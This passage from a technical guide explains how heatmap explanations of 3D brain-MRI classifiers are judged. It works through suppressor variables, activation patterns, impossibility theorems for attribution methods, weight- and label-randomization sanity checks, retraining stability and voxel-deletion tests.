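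Redundant voxels cause the opposite problem. Suppose the score is min(1, x₁ + x₂) and both voxels are 1, as if either hippocampus were enough for the diagnosis. Setting one voxel to 0 leaves the score at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. By the definition above, with δ = 1, the score therefore depends on neither voxel, even though it depends on the pair. Yet if patients have 1 in both voxels and controls have 0, each voxel is perfectly associated with the diagnosis. The score is flat when both voxels are 1, so Input × Gradient produces an empty map, while Integrated Gradients from zero gives each voxel 0.5.

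The obvious fix is to define dependence for sets of voxels that change together. This is practically necessary in 3D, because neighbouring voxels in an MRI scan are often nearly identical. But a scan with ten million voxels has too many sets to check them all, so someone has to choose which to check, such as the regions of an anatomical atlas.

Association can also miss voxels that a network depends on. Let voxels x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the disease be present exactly when they are equal. Neither voxel alone is associated with the diagnosis, but together they determine it. A network that multiplies them depends on both, yet a heatmap that stayed within the outer limit would have to leave both blank. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty for photographs, where the information about the class may lie entirely in how pixels relate to one another.

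| Case | Score depends on, one voxel at a time | Associated with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressor: x₁ − x₂ predicts s | x₁ and x₂ | x₁ |
| Redundancy: min(1, x₁ + x₂) | neither | x₁ and x₂ |
| Interaction: x₁ · x₂ | x₁ and x₂ | neither |
| Redundant voxels, but the network uses only x₁ | x₁ | x₁ and x₂ |

### From weights to activation patterns

Brain researchers encountered suppressors before heatmaps of deep networks became common. They trained linear classifiers on recordings from scalp electrodes or functional MRI, plotted the weights over the brain, and took large weights as signs of activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why this is a mistake in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They contrast a surgeon, who needs to know where a brain function originates before cutting, with the designer of a brain-computer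 interface, who needs to read out a mental state as accurately as possible. They consider both aims equally important, but a classifier's weights serve only the second.

Their argument depends on the distinction between backward and forward models. A classifier is a *backward model*, which computes an estimate of the signal from the data, ŝ = wᵀx. A *forward model* describes how the signal appears in the data, x = aŝ + ε, where ε is noise. The vector a is the *activation pattern*. Its entries give the strength and sign of the signal in each channel, which is what the surgeon wants to know.

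One can compute a from w in two steps. Require the noise to be uncorrelated with ŝ, and take the covariance of both sides of the forward model with ŝ. This gives Cov(x, ŝ) = a · Var(ŝ). Since ŝ = wᵀx, the left-hand side equals Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the data. So

$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}$$

In the head-size example, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. With w = (1, −1) and Var(ŝ) = 1, the pattern is

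$$a=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

and the suppressor drops out. Weights and patterns are proportional for a single output if the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable, and real brain recordings almost never have uncorrelated channels.

The sign of a weight doesn't identify the suppressor either. In another example from the paper, two classes differ only in x₁, which has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, compared with 0.04 for x₂. The optimal classifier reaches 0.92 by giving x₂ twice the weight of x₁, and both weights are positive.

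Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets on an 8 × 8 grid of channels. The class signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners. The weights of three logistic-regression classifiers correlated with the true signal pattern at 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76. The activation patterns computed from those weights correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99. All the classifiers put large weights in the upper right, where the signal was absent, and did so consistently enough across repetitions that a significance test would have found those weights significant. Penalties that keep weights small or set many to zero improved the correlation but did not remove the misleading weights in that corner.

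The plain covariance between each channel and the class label, which requires no classifier, did about as well as the patterns. This result is encouraging for the surgeon, but less so for someone who wants to learn about a particular classifier.

### Whether a heatmap should leave suppressors out

Wilming and colleagues applied the same design to heatmap methods. They trained linear classifiers, including a single-layer neural network, on 8 × 8 pixel images with the same arrangement of signal and distractor. They scored each map by how well its absolute values separated signal pixels from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

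Even when the classifiers were almost always right, most methods highlighted the upper-right corner, which held only the distractor. These methods included gradients, two LRP rules, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs around one image. LRP gave that corner more relevance than the corner that held only the signal. LIME's scores levelled off near 0.6. Activation patterns scored best, close to 1, along with methods built on them, such as PatternNet, which passes patterns instead of weights back through the network.

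These results are for linear problems, and Wilming and colleagues do not expect the solutions to carry over to non-linear problems in general. They also say the extent of the problem in real applications is hard to estimate. Suppressors may therefore occur in 3D networks, but how often is unknown.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) replaced the simulation with formulas for a two-feature problem. The gradient gives the suppressor a non-zero value whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. So does a simple deletion test, which removes a feature and measures how much worse the predictions become. In the head-size example, removing x₂ leaves x₁ as the predictor, and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, the same as guessing the average for everybody. A deletion test would therefore count against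 any map that left x₂ blank, because the test assumes that a correct map shows which features the model depends on.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, attribute this to researchers building algorithms first and asking later what they compute. If importance isn't defined beforehand, whatever the algorithm highlights counts as important. They propose a minimum requirement, the *statistical association property*, which says that a feature given significant importance must be associated with the target. They argue that people use heatmaps to check models, discover new facts and choose interventions, and that each use assumes this property holds. In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model corrects for age, and a doctor who sees age highlighted may mistake it for a risk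 factor. Alternatively, the doctor may know that age is unrelated to the disease and wrongly reject a sound model.

Still, there is a good case for keeping suppressors in the map. If a healthy person with a large head has s = 0 and d = 2, both voxels are 2 and the score is correctly 0. If another hospital's software then crops the scan and sets x₂ to zero, the score rises to 2, higher than that of the patient in the earlier example. An engineer checking where the network is vulnerable needs to see x₂ on the map, and an activation pattern would hide it.

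Activation patterns can also be misleading about which inputs a network uses. A worse model might ignore x₂ and output x₁/2, the best linear prediction from x₁ alone. Its activation pattern is (2, 1), because head size still contaminates the output and x₂ therefore covaries with the output. This pattern highlights x₂, which the model ignores, while the better model's pattern leaves x₂ blank even though that model uses it. In their neuroimaging paper, Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that noise remaining in the output makes noise channels appear in the pattern. They recommend judging a pattern only together with the classifier's accuracy. In the benchmark of Wilming and colleagues, PatternNet's maps for single images looked like its average map and hardly like the images they were meant to explain. Such maps would not help show why patients A and B in the Alzheimer's study got such different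 results.

The critics accept part of this. Wilming and colleagues grant that influence on the output is useful for debugging, and Haufe and colleagues, in their call for formal definitions, describe a developer who wants to know all the features a model uses in order to prune the others. They still object that "use" is unclear. In the head-size data, the output x₁ − x₂ equals s and is statistically independent of x₂. A person with a bigger head would have higher values in both voxels but the same score. Only an edit that changes x₂ and leaves x₁ alone changes the score, and no real head produces such a scan. This is a fair point, but cropping software does produce such scans, and networks are often given scans processed with new software.

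It seems best to judge a heatmap by the claim it is meant to support. If the claim is that the network used certain voxels, the map should show the voxels its output depends on, so a map that highlights a suppressor is correct. If the claim is about disease, a highlighted voxel should at least be associated with the disease when considered by itself. Wilming and colleagues suggest applying both standards by keeping only the highlighted features that are also associated with the target. In the example, this keeps x₁. The discarded voxel is still worth checking, since it may be a suppressor or half of an interaction. Passing the filter is weak evidence that a feature reflects disease, because a feature that reflects a scanner difference between patients and controls would pass too.

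Anyone who scores heatmaps against a region chosen in advance is deciding, perhaps without noticing, that a correct heatmap would highlight that region. If the network uses a suppressor outside the region, a heatmap that faithfully shows it gets a lower score. This possibility also applies to the UK Biobank benchmark.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even if a heatmap only has to show how the score depends on each feature, many heatmap values do not show this. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to know how varying one feature within δ of its current value affects the score, for instance whether the score rises or falls. The user sees only the feature's attribution, the number that the heatmap method assigns to it.

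The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature gets the attribution the method would give it for its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

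One voxel is enough to show the idea. Let its brightness be 2 in the scan and 0 in the baseline, and let δ be 0.5. Three networks have the following scores, with straight lines in between:

| Network | Score at 0 | At 1.5 | At 2 (the scan) | At 2.5 | Effect of brightening the voxel | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | raises the score | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | lowers the score | 1 |
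| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | none | 1 |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 2 − 1 = 1 in every row. The attribution depends only on the scores at the scan and at the baseline, but the user asked about the slope near the scan. Because the score can curve between those two points, any behaviour near the scan is compatible with any baseline score. For example, raising network A's score at 0 from 1 to 2 would reduce the attribution to zero without changing anything near the scan.

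Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such counterexamples exist for every scan, every feature and every pair of local behaviours, provided that the baseline lies outside the interval of interest and the class of models is rich enough. Sufficiently large ReLU networks are rich enough, because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function. Now let a user decide between two behaviours, say rising and falling, by any rule that looks only at the attribution. Call the probability of recognizing a falling score the sensitivity and that of recognizing a rising score the specificity, each for the least favourable network. Then

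$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip reaches 0.5 for both, and no rule can beat that trade-off.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is 1, −1 and 0 for networks A, B and C. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient separates sensitive from insensitive features without error when the changes are small enough. The redundancy example shows that this guarantee does not hold for larger changes. Grad-CAM is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it either.

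The proof as it stands does not cover LRP. LRP's conservation of relevance resembles completeness, but the theorem assumes that an attribution depends only on the function a network computes. An LRP map also depends on how the layers implement that function, which is why merging normalization layers can change it. LRP could still fail in the same way as the methods the theorem covers.

The theorem concerns the least favourable network, which training may never produce, but Bilodeau and colleagues also examined less extreme cases. For a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, they prove that under mild conditions a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of small images, and compared the attributions from several methods with the measured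 effect of changing one feature at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the table datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

The image result is more worrying for brain scans, because it also covers methods that the theorem does not. But it concerns only single pixels, ten per image, and few people who look at a brain map care about one voxel. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments did not test groups.

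For a linear model, all these methods still recover the local behaviour exactly. For other models, knowing more than the architecture, for example that the network's score changes in a simple way between baseline and scan, may allow conclusions that the theorem otherwise rules out. Integrated Gradients also still divides the difference between the baseline's score and the scan's score among the voxels, but it is a mistake to read a voxel's share as a prediction of what would happen if that voxel changed.

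Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the network directly. To find out whether the score depends on a feature, change the feature at random n times and see whether the score ever moves by more than ε. If the score can change at most L times as fast as the feature, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence with a probability of at least

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

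With L = 1, a change of up to 5% in the feature and a threshold of 1% in the score, five runs of the network give a probability of 92%. The number of runs rises steeply when several features may vary independently. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues arrive at roughly 20,000 runs for a probability of 90%. A hippocampus contains thousands of voxels, so nobody will establish by brute force whether *any* change to it could matter. A narrower question, whether the score changes when the hippocampus takes on the values of one particular healthy brain, requires only one extra run, but someone has to choose that brain and justify the choice.

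## Testing whether the heatmap follows the trained network

A heatmap that explains a trained network has to change when the network changes. This requirement is much weaker than either definition of a correct map, and researchers can check it without a mask or a theory of the disease. They scramble the network's learned weights, compute the map again and compare it with the original. Some popular methods produce a map that hardly changes after the weights are scrambled.

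### Scrambling the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the two randomization tests that later work builds on. They had noticed that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. An edge detector uses no network and no training, yet its output for a photograph of a bird can be mistaken for an explanation of why a network answered "bird". On a brain scan, it would trace the ventricles and the folds of the cortex.

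The weight test starts from a trained network and one image:

1. Compute the heatmap.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map for the same image again.
3. Move down one layer at a time, leaving the layers above scrambled, until no learned weight remains.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

In a second version, the researcher scrambles one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, to isolate how the map depends on that layer. Adebayo and colleagues ran both versions on Inception v3, a large network for photographs, and on small networks for images of digits and clothing. They scrambled Inception v3 in 17 blocks.

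The maps were compared using four measures. Two were Spearman correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The fourth correlates the edge directions in the two maps.

In the label test, the researcher shuffles the training labels and trains a network of the same design until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network can do this only by memorizing, so its accuracy on new images stays at chance. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the real labels. Adebayo and colleagues argue that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the maps stayed the same, they could not have been explaining the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

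Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In the weight test, both failing methods produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. This result is somewhat overstated because a programming error, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie*, had kept these maps identical when the early layers changed. But in their own run, the Guided Backpropagation map still did not change after they randomized the last layer, which produces the prediction.

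With Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients, the bird remained recognizable after several blocks were scrambled, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high. Both methods multiply the derivatives by the image, so its outline survives even when the derivatives are random. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same immediate drop for Integrated Gradients.

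Empty background makes this worse in brain scans. Suppose a head fills 40% of the volume and two maps are zero outside it. Inside it, their values are independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The maps' signed values have a correlation of 0, but their absolute values have a correlation of 0.51 because both maps are zero in the same places. A method could therefore fail the test when absolute values are compared over the whole volume, even if it passes when signed values are compared inside the head.

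### Why z-plus maps lose track of the later layers

Sixt and colleagues extended the weight test to LRP and found a mathematical reason for failure. Under the z-plus rule, which counts only positive contributions, each layer passes relevance down by multiplying it with a matrix that has no negative entries:

$$R_{\text{voxels}} = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+ \, R_{\text{output}}$$

Each column of the product shows how one unit at the top spreads its relevance over the voxels. If all columns have the same proportions, it makes no difference which unit the relevance came from. Multiplying a small matrix by itself shows how quickly the columns become alike:

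$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^2=\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^3=\begin{pmatrix}13&8\\8&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The ratios of the top entry to the bottom entry in the two columns are 2 and 1 for M, 1.67 and 1.5 for M², and 1.625 and 1.6 for M³. After one layer, the first unit would split its relevance between two voxels 67% to 33%, and the second would split it 50% to 50%. After three layers, the splits would be 61.9% to 38.1% and 61.5% to 38.5%, which are too close to tell apart on a colour scale.

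A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one another has *rank one*. Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of a sequence of non-negative matrices approaches rank one as the sequence grows, if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Each multiplication mixes the existing columns without subtracting any, so the new columns lie between the old ones. Gradients and LRP-0 allow subtraction, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

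Real networks have few layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured how closely the directions converge in practice. They put two different random sets of relevance values into a late layer, passed both down and scored the similarity of the resulting directions, with 1 meaning identical. All the modified backpropagation methods they tested reached at least 0.99, except LRP-0 and DeepLift. In a six-layer network, the median for z-plus was above 0.999999. The alpha-beta rule also converged at its most common setting (α = 2, β = 1). Much larger values reduced convergence in one network, but the maps were noisy.

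Sixt and colleagues used an unscrambled photograph network to produce z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from a picture containing both animals, and the two maps were almost identical. Over 200 images, the SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

| Method | Effect on the map of scrambling the later layers | Tested by |
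|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, Grad-CAM | clear change | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients | signs change, outlines remain | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Guided Backpropagation | almost none | both studies |
| Z-plus; alpha 2, beta 1 | almost none, apart from a possible change of sign | Sixt and colleagues |
| LRP-0 on dense layers, z-plus or alpha-beta on convolutions | regions get brighter or dimmer, detail remains | Sixt and colleagues |
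| LRP-0, DeepLift | clear change | Sixt and colleagues |

The composite in the fifth row matters most for medical imaging. Sixt and colleagues compared directions separately at each location of a convolutional layer, so even when the similarity is 1, the later layers can still determine how much relevance each location gets. In VGG-16, an older network trained on photographs, the composite's map changed when the weights were scrambled, but only in coarse patches. Such a map of a brain could perhaps be informative about the temporal lobe as a whole, while its fine detail came from the early filters. In ResNet-50, the composite did not solve the problem, partly because that network averages over all locations before its last layer.

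Böhle and colleagues made most of their Alzheimer's maps with the z-plus rule. Sixt and colleagues mention these maps and suggest that the problem may be harmless there, because local features predict the disease and a brain scan contains no second object to confuse the explanation. That is a reasonable defence of using the map to locate suspicious tissue, but not of using it to explain why the network output "89% Alzheimer's". If z-plus converges as strongly in this network as in the six-layer one, the map for "healthy" would show almost the same pattern, which could be checked with one more backward pass per patient.

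Tinauer and colleagues, who also used z-plus in their study of the Graz scans, grant the objection that some layers could lose influence on the map, but cite work in which the method passed the randomization tests. The version tested in that work computed maps for all classes and then removed the less relevant pixels from the final map. Plain z-plus does not compare classes, so the extended method's pass is little evidence that the plain one would pass too.

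### Objections to the tests

People have used the weight test to rank methods, but Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that it cannot support a ranking. Several of them helped invent LRP, which does badly on the test, but their arguments can be judged on their merits. They began by noting that Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants looked worse than gradient methods when the weights were scrambled, but better when the highlighted patches of the image were blurred.

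Part of the explanation lies in the similarity measure. One factor of SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a small window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A random number generator would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage that has nothing to do with explaining the network.

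Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same when the later layers are scrambled. If the early layers do not respond to a voxel, the later layers cannot either, so the voxel should have no relevance before or after scrambling. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. For example, one group of units may be at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. If both have random weights and the more active group raises the next unit's value, the less active group matches or exceeds that contribution at most about 3% of the time.

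Many networks also contain skip connections, which carry values around a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of a ResNet-34 and found that the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated. The LRP map hardly changed either, which was correct given the similar scores. The brain-age network of Siegel and colleagues has the same kind of architecture, so anyone testing it should check how much the predicted age changes before treating an unchanged map as a failure.

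These arguments explain some similarity after scrambling, but not why the cat and dog maps are almost identical, because that comparison leaves the network intact and changes only the class being explained. Binder and colleagues accept that scrambling should alter the explanation. They want researchers to use the result only as a yes-or-no answer, and in the 2023 version they warn against making it the primary criterion for choosing a method.

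Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in this test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network's map should highlight it, but an untrained network's map may well do so too, since even random filters respond to strokes. The maps would then match through no fault of the method. They therefore built tasks in which only part of the image determined the label. In one, each image combined a photograph from a first group, such as an espresso, with one from a second group, such as a baboon, and the label came from the first. The trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while a random network's map covered both. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the test on these tasks.

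Brain scans resemble the digits more than the pairs because every scan shows one head in a standard position, with prominent ventricle edges. A map that barely changes may reflect this uniformity. But the passes for Guided Backpropagation are also limited evidence, because Yona and Greenfeld compared the trained network with a completely random one. A method that depends on the early layers but ignores the later ones can pass that comparison, since the early layers differ too.

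*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT reduces the effect of noise by sampling. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure, scrambles all the weights at once and checks whether the map becomes more complex, or roughly, more disordered. A random number generator should no longer score best, because its output is equally disordered before and after scrambling. The earlier workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), reports that both versions are more reliable than the original. But scrambling all the weights at once gives no information about individual layers, so Efficient MPRT cannot replace the step-by-step test for z-plus maps.

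*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends these maps differently, arguing that they represent the input information that goes into a decision rather than scoring the inputs. Under that interpretation, insensitivity to the last layer is less surprising, but readers could no longer treat the colours as shares of the Alzheimer's score, which is how LRP papers usually introduce them.

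Passing a randomization test proves very little. If a method passes, a version that ranks the voxels in reverse order, with the least important first, also passes, because reversing both the trained and randomized networks' maps leaves the Spearman correlation between them unchanged. A clear failure is more informative, provided that the network's output really changed, because it shows that the map depends on something other than what produced the output. Randomization tests are best used as one part of a comparison of methods, as Thomas, Ré and Poldrack used them on functional MRI.

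### Training the same network again

Ordinary training also uses random numbers to set the starting weights and the order of the scans. Two training runs on the same data can therefore reach the same accuracy with different weights. If their heatmaps highlight different regions, a paper based on one run reports regions that another run might not have highlighted.

*Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks* (Eitel and Ritter, 2019) examined this question in Alzheimer's MRI by training a network repeatedly. *Understanding the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Biomarker Research* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a conference abstract, did the same for a 3D network with five convolutional blocks. Shi, Wang and colleagues trained the network from ten random starts on scans of 166 people with Alzheimer's disease and 512 healthy people from OASIS-3, a public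 collection. They measured how well the ten maps agreed with an intraclass correlation, which treats each network as a rater and equals 1 when all raters agree. None of the six methods tested, which included Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Input × Gradient, exceeded 0.5.

This result is weaker evidence against the heatmaps than it looks, because the networks performed poorly. Their overall accuracy was 75%, and they did much worse on patients than on healthy people. Calling everybody healthy would be right for 512 of the 678 people, or 75.5%. If the test scans had a similar mix, the networks had learned little that was useful, and there is no reason to expect ten such networks to rely on the same parts of the scan.

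Even good networks can produce different maps, either because the heatmap method is unstable or because the networks use different voxels. The left and right hippocampus tend to shrink together in Alzheimer's disease, so one network could rely mostly on the left and another mostly on the right. Their maps would hardly overlap, but both would be faithful. Shi and colleagues recognize this ambiguity and try to remove it by ranking the values within each map before comparing the maps. Ranking puts the maps on a common scale, but the left hippocampus would still rank high in one map and low in the other.

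Separating the two explanations requires comparing the networks without heatmaps. Overall accuracy is too crude for this. It is better to record each network's scores for individual scans, then make the same edit to each scan, such as replacing the left hippocampus with one from a healthy brain, and measure how each network's score changes.

| | Networks respond alike to the edits | Networks respond differently |
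|---|---|---|
| **Maps agree** | what a faithful method should produce | the method misses a real difference |
| **Maps differ** | the method is probably unstable | the difference may be real |

The edits limit what the table can show. Two networks may respond alike when a whole hippocampus is removed but still use different parts of it, and an edited scan may not look like any real brain.

The method can also add randomness. Running SmoothGrad twice on the same network and scan, with new noise each time, shows how much of the disagreement comes from averaging too few noisy copies. Gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and LRP involve no random draws, so they should return the same map every time, apart from rounding errors.

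Newer 3D work compares heatmaps between networks for other reasons. *Clever Hans effect in a widely used Alzheimer’s disease MRI dataset* (2025) used structural similarity to compare the heatmaps of eight configurations of one architecture, each trained on a differently preprocessed version of the ADNI scans. Interpreting such a comparison requires knowing how similar the heatmaps are between training runs on the same version. For example, a similarity of 0.6 between two versions would suggest that preprocessing changed the heatmaps if two runs on the same version reached 0.9, but not if they also reached only 0.6.

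Heatmaps can be stable under retraining and still be wrong. An edge detector, for example, gives the same picture for every network, so retraining would not change its output. LRP and SmoothGrad gave contradictory results about the ventricles in multiple sclerosis, and the contradiction remained after retraining.

### Shifting the brightness and adding small changes

The ambiguity disappears if two networks are known to give the same output for every scan. Kindermans and colleagues built such a pair in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017). As in the earlier example with shifted voxels, add a constant c to every voxel and correct the biases in the first layer to compensate:

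$$\sum_i w_i(x_i+c)+\Big(b-c\sum_i w_i\Big)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b$$

At the borders of a 3D scan, the program must also pad with c instead of zero, or the equality fails there.

Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM give the same map for both networks. The shift adds c times the derivative to each voxel's value in the Input × Gradient map. The Integrated Gradients map changes if its baseline stays at zero, but not if the baseline also shifts by c. The LRP map stays the same if the first layer uses the flat rule, which ignores voxel values, but generally changes under the z-plus rule, which uses them.

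A map that changes after the input shift does not prove that the method is wrong, because zero then stands for a different brightness. An unaffected map is also only weak evidence for a method, since Guided Backpropagation is unaffected by the shift too.

A related check is to change the scan so slightly that the score hardly moves, then see whether the map changes a lot. Adebayo and colleagues cite Ghorbani and colleagues and Kindermans and colleagues for showing that people can manipulate explanations in this general way. But a faithful gradient map may have to change sharply. In the two-voxel network used earlier to compare the methods, an input of (1.01, 1) gives a score of −0.7325 and derivatives of (1.75, −2.5). At (0.99, 1), the score is −0.7475, but one hidden unit has switched off and the derivatives are (−0.25, −0.5). Both maps are correct, but they are of little use to a doctor,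 who wants an explanation that stays stable under the noise of an ordinary scan.

For medical images, realistic changes are more informative than changes designed to be as disruptive as possible. Two scans of the same person on the same day are ideal. Adding noise similar to the scanner's own, or moving the head by half a voxel, is nearly as good. After a movement, the researcher has to realign the maps before comparing them, or a good map will be counted as unstable.

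### A protocol for a 3D study

An edge detector passes the retraining check perfectly and a random number generator passes the weight test, although neither uses the network and each fails the other test. The most useful measure therefore combines the two tests. Maps from independently trained networks should resemble one another clearly more than they resemble maps from scrambled networks. The following plan uses this comparison.

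The test should use at least five networks trained on the real labels and five trained on shuffled labels, each from a new random start. Ten networks can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the lowest p-value a permutation test can give is 0.004. With three networks in each group, there are only 20 ways, and p cannot fall below 0.05. Training ten networks on the real labels would be better and would give 45 pairs of maps, though the pairs are not independent because each network appears in nine of them. Weight scrambling needs no training, so ten random draws at each step are practical.

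In the label test, a study should shuffle the labels by person, not by scan. In a collection with several scans per person, shuffling by scan would give many people both diagnoses. A network trained on shuffled labels also has to fit them, and a small network may be unable to. Tinauer and colleagues shrank their network to 0.3 million weights to stop it from overfitting. If a network cannot memorize the shuffled labels, the study should report this and rely on the weight test.

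The main measure of similarity between heatmaps should be the signed Spearman correlation over the voxels inside the head, computed on the raw maps before any smoothing or colour cut-off. SSIM can be added, with a stated window size and a smoothed noise map as a reference point. Since most readers care about regions, the comparison should be repeated on relevance summed by region.

The heatmap for each class should be computed from the scores before the softmax. With two classes, the softmax probabilities always add up to one, so their gradient maps are exact opposites and look identical in absolute value. A z-plus map that looks the same for "healthy" and "Alzheimer's" may not show how the network tells them apart.

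A report of this test should give the change in the score next to the change in the map for each scrambling step. It should also give each network's accuracy separately for patients and controls, how closely the networks' scores agree on individual scans, and the full spread of similarities rather than only the mean. It should show the maps of the two real-label networks that agree least, so that readers can judge how much the published picture depends on one training run.

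## Testing by removing the highlighted voxels

A heatmap can pass every randomization test and still rank the voxels incorrectly. Researchers check the ranking by removing the highest-ranked voxels and recording how far the network's score falls. If the score hardly changes, either the network did not use those voxels or other voxels carry the same information, as in the redundancy example.

A network needs a number for every voxel, so researchers can remove a voxel only by replacing its value with another. The choice of replacement value can determine the result.

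### Deletion, insertion and the random control

The deletion test works like this for one scan:

1. Compute the heatmap for one class and rank the voxels from most to least relevant.
2. Replace the top few percent with a placeholder, such as zero, and run the network again.
3. Record the score, replace the next few percent, and continue.
4. Start again from the original scan and remove the same numbers of voxels in random order.

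Suppose a network gives a patient an Alzheimer's score of 0.9, and the test produces these invented numbers:

| Voxels removed | Most relevant first | Random order | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

A common summary is the mean drop, also called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If s(k) is the score after step k and there are K steps, then

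$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(s(0)-s(k)\big)$$

For the map this is (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6)/3 = 0.47, and for the random order it is (0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.12. The random order is needed for comparison because removing almost anything from a scan will lower the score somewhat. Other papers, including *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), use the area *under* the curve, where a smaller number is better.

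The last column gives the score after removing the least relevant voxels first, which should stay high if the map is good. The mean gap between this column and the first is 0.39 here. The gap is larger when a map correctly ranks both the most and the least relevant voxels.

Insertion starts from an empty scan and restores the most relevant voxels first. If insertion and deletion use the same placeholder, a scan with only its top 10% of voxels restored is identical to one with its bottom 90% removed, so the insertion curve is the least-relevant-first deletion curve read backwards. The names also vary between papers. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) calls its least-relevant-first test "deletion", so a larger area under the curve is better there, and a reader who assumed the usual most-relevant-first order would rank the methods in reverse.

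A single area score can also hide where the curves differ. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), which tested maps of medical images, a simple occlusion map did better at first, but the proposed masks overtook it after about 20% of the pixels and had the better area overall. Someone who looks only at the brightest few percent of a heatmap might still prefer the occlusion map. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found something similar for Integrated Gradients, whose curve fell by far the fastest at the start and then flattened. In this context, the review mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mislead a network, and notes that LRP and occlusion did not run into them. A steep start can therefore mean that the map highlights a few pixels where small changes easily mislead the network.

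Brain age needs extra care because a predicted age has no chance level to fall towards, as a classifier's confidence does, and removing voxels with negative relevance should increase it. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) covers this kind of output. For a brain-age map with signed relevance, it makes sense to remove the positive and negative voxels in separate runs and check that the predicted age falls in the first and rises in the second.

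### What a hole does to the score

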